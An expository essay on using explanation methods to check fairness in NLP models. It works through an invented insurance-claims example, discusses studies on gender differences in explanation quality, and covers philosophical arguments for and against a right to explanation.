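Researchers often give fairness as a reason for developing explanation methods, but they have seldom used the methods to check it. For *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022), Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues searched a large archive of language research and found only a handful of papers that used explanations to check fairness. Adding some studies from elsewhere brought their list to seven, almost all about detecting hate speech. Most of the archive papers explained just a few examples to illustrate a bias.

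One difficulty is that explanations are about how a model reaches its results, while nearly all the standard measures of fairness compare those results for different groups. These measures assess outcome fairness rather than procedural fairness, which concerns whether the model reaches its results in an acceptable way.

An invented example shows how much the insurer could learn from outcomes alone. The insurer has 1,000 claims from each of two districts, and experts have established which were valid.

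| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 40 of 800 (5%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Invalid claims refused | 180 of 200 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| All claims refused | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |
| Refusals that were right | 180 of 220 (82%) | 360 of 420 (86%) |

Demographic parity compares how often the model refuses each group. The gap here is 20 points, mostly because more of South's claims are invalid. Even if the model had refused only 5% of valid claims in South, it would still have refused 39% of all claims there. Predictive parity compares how often the refusals are right, and South does slightly better by this measure. Equality of odds compares error rates, and South does worse because its valid claims are twice as likely to be refused.

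Someone has to decide which of these measures matters. The error rate for valid claims seems the most relevant to accountability because it concerns people the insurer owed money, and calculating it doesn't require an explanation of the model.

A compliance officer who read explanations instead would probably miss the problem. A single refusal from South might look entirely reasonable, and its explanation would not show that such mistakes were twice as common there. As with other faults, local explanations would help her mainly if she already suspected the bias. Balkır and colleagues add that it is hard to tell from a few cases how far a bias extends.

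She may also fail to recognise a bias when she sees it. Some groups use words among themselves that are insults when outsiders use them. If a hate speech classifier flags such a post and highlights the word, a moderator who doesn't know how the group uses it may think the explanation confirms the decision. Other biases don't depend on particular words. For example, some techniques for protecting privacy during training reduce a model's accuracy more for groups that are rare in the data.

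The most common way to check fairness with explanations is to see whether a model relies on words openly associated with a group, such as "she". Balkır and colleagues compare this to the much-criticised idea that a decision is fair if the decision-maker doesn't know who belongs to which group. The insurer's model might ignore "Mrs" but penalise expressions that women use more often. Swapping the names in pairs of claims would also miss this, because the expressions would stay the same.

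Comparing outcomes is harder for text than for forms with a box for each characteristic. The insurer probably knows where its customers live but not their ethnicity, and guessing it from their writing would raise privacy and consent problems. The insurer also has to pay experts to find out which refused claims were valid. Once it has found a gap, explanations become more useful. The engineer can compute word scores for the 60 valid claims that the model refused in South and use them to decide what to test.

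Plausible explanations are not evidence that a model is fair. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained text classifiers on two datasets, using methods meant to make either the models fairer or their explanations more plausible. They found that fairness and explainability were independent, and that the methods for reducing bias did not always make the models fairer.

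People can also make a harmful model's explanations look harmless. An ombudsman or regulator should therefore test the model's outputs directly and not rely only on explanations the insurer prepared.

### Better explanations for some people than for others

A model can be equally accurate for two groups while its explanations are worse for one of them. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested this on five language models, using six methods of scoring words, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. They measured how faithful and simple the explanations were, and how much they changed when the input changed slightly.

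Comprehensiveness, one of their measures of faithfulness, is easy to apply to the insurer's model. Suppose the model gives a man's claim and a woman's claim each a 90% probability of refusal. The engineer deletes the five highest-scoring words from each claim. The probability falls to 40% for the man's claim and 70% for the woman's, so the comprehensiveness scores are 0.50 and 0.20. The woman's explanation leaves out more of what led to the refusal. One pair proves little, but the same difference across hundreds of pairs would be a serious problem.

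Many of the study's tests used pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". The quality of the explanations differed significantly by gender in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, though not always in men's favour. Chance alone would produce a significant difference in about 5%.

In 54.8% of the combinations, the difference was also large enough for Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues to call it considerable, but they set the threshold at only a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means that a random explanation from the better-served group scores better than one from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were served equally well.

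The researchers trained two models from scratch on only the balanced sentence pairs, and more than 80% of the runs still showed a significant difference. They conclude that biased training data is not the whole cause and that the explanation methods also contribute.

The balanced pairs are an unusual test, though, because the model had to identify the gender in each sentence, which made the gendered words especially important. Differences were generally less common when the task was to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants, and a claims model may depend on gender even less. Still, the insurer can't assume that its explanations are equally good for everyone. Comparing error rates isn't enough to check, because the study's models were about as accurate for one gender as for the other on the sentence pairs, even though their explanations differed in quality.

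Accountability can suffer when two people are equally likely to be wrongly refused but one is less likely to find out. If the man's explanation mentions the letterhead and the woman's mentions only the months-long leak, he has grounds for a complaint and she seems to have none.

### Could the insurer do without explanations?

Several philosophers doubt that explanations deserve so much attention. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that interpretability is usually a means to another end, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that people who treat it as the problem to solve may overlook other ways of reaching that end. Krishnan also argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Pedeferri (2021), summarising the paper, explains that tracing the causes of a network's output need not justify it, much as a description of someone's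 neurons would be a strange answer to a request for their reasons.

The kitchen claim supports much of this. The claimant mainly wants the right decision, and the insurer could have an expert decide her claim without seeing the model's recommendation. If the expert finds that the leak was sudden, the insurer pays, even if nobody knows about the letterhead. This corrects the mistake more reliably than giving her word scores.

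But fresh decisions are expensive, so the insurer would probably offer them only on request. To judge whether a request is worthwhile, the claimant needs to know why the insurer refused her claim. A fresh decision also doesn't change the model, so the insurer may refuse the surveyor's next client too.

In a related argument about medicine, the philosopher Alex John London says that careful testing matters more than explanation where people understand causes poorly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Surgeons removed far more tissue from breast cancer patients than necessary because of a plausible theory, until trials showed it was false. London argues that preferring a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths. London would limit each model to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, and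 keep checking it.

Suppose the insurer's model decides 95% of claims correctly and its handlers 88%. Over 10,000 claims, the model would make 500 mistakes and the handlers 1,200. Rejecting the model because nobody can fully explain it would mean 700 more wrong decisions, which is a lot to accept for the sake of intelligibility.

The comparison with medicine is limited, because a trial can record which patients recover, while whether a leak was "gradual" is a judgement about a contract. If the insurer scores its model against handlers' past decisions, a model that copies all of them, including the mistakes, will get a perfect score.

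London discusses a similar problem with a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct because hospitals routinely gave these patients intensive care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been dangerous. London recommends being clear about what the data can show and testing the model for its intended use. For the insurer, this would mean paying experts to judge a sample of claims independently.

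An insurer can also state what should make a claim fail, because it wrote the policy, whereas a doctor may not know what causes a disease or why a drug works. The insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim, so the claimant has reason to want more than its assurance that the model is accurate. And a test that finds 500 mistakes in 10,000 claims doesn't show whether the model got her claim wrong.

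### Acting for oneself under someone else's rules

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people, such as the claimant, need to be able to look after their own interests in institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily avoid. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, adjusting one's behaviour to them, and getting mistakes corrected. People who don't know the rules can't do any of these properly.

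One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used the score to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have known that the score was grounds for a complaint. They would have needed the employer's reasons for using the test before they could challenge it.

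These reasons need not describe every step of a calculation. Vredenburgh gives the example of an Australian system that estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their yearly income. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would assume she had earned $1,000 a fortnight throughout, and might demand that she repay benefits she was entitled to. Once people knew the general method, they could show that their debts were mistaken without a detailed explanation of their own cases.

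On this view, the insurer owes the claimant the rule it applied and the reasons the rule fits her claim. For example, it could tell her that the policy excludes gradual damage, that it counts any leak of more than a month as gradual, and that the surveyor dated her leak to the spring. This would be much more useful to her than word scores, because she could then look for a water bill showing that the leak began in June.

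It is debatable whether a household insurer is the kind of institution Vredenburgh has in mind. The claimant chose her insurer, but once the kitchen has flooded she can't take the claim to another one.

The letterhead is a harder test for this argument because it isn't one of the insurer's rules, so an honest summary of the rules would leave it out. Vredenburgh also proposes free experts to help people understand and challenge decisions, and they might find the fault. An adviser who had seen 30 refusals involving the same surveying firm could spot a pattern that no single claimant would notice, and would in effect be testing outcomes for the people affected.

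Vredenburgh is more optimistic about the cost of explanations than the evidence from language systems warrants. The argument relies partly on computer scientists having cheap ways to extract approximate rules from complicated models. But such rules can misdescribe the model, and Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. Where the stakes are high and people can't find out how to comply with the rules, the proposed right would sometimes prohibit an opaque model.

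Other philosophers reject a general right on these grounds. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. Cordasco and Véliz argue that when the criteria for a decision can't be fixed in advance, insisting on explanations that people can check would make decisions worse. They think any duty to explain those decisions must have other grounds, such as legality, fairness and trust.

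That second objection is stronger for hiring than for insurance. An employer may recognise a good candidate for reasons nobody had written down, but an insurer should not find new grounds for refusing a claim while reading it. The insurer promised to pay unless certain conditions applied, so asking it which condition applied is reasonable and doesn't have to make its decisions less accurate.

### Which aims need only the results?

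Outcome testing could meet several of the aims that practitioners have for explanations.

| Aim | Would outcome testing be enough? | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reassure a client that the model is reliable | Largely | Kinds of claim that are missing from the test |
| Choose between two models | Largely | Faults that the test data share with the training data |
| Show that groups get equal results | Yes, if the insurer knows who belongs to each group | Unfair reasoning that happens to produce equal results |
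| Find the cause of a fault | Partly | Ideas about what to test |
| Learn something new from the model's patterns | No | The patterns themselves |
| Give a refused claimant reasons, including where the law requires them | No | The grounds for her own refusal |

The distinction is less sharp than it appears in the philosophical dispute. When the engineer deletes the letterhead and reruns the model, she tests an outcome and also learns why the model refused the claim. Statistics about other people's claims don't give the claimant a reason that she can dispute.

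The insurer could use outcome testing to check whether its reasons help people hold it to account. It could send refused claimants one of two letters at random. Both would give the true reason, but one would also set out the rule, the evidence that might change the decision and how to get free advice. Experts would then decide a sample of the claims afresh, and the insurer would pay any it had wrongly refused.

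Suppose 10% of wrongly refused claimants complain after the shorter letter and 30% after the longer one, while 5% of people with invalid claims complain after either. The longer letter would then have helped people recognise the insurer's mistakes. If complaints fell in both groups instead, the longer letter would only have persuaded people to give up.
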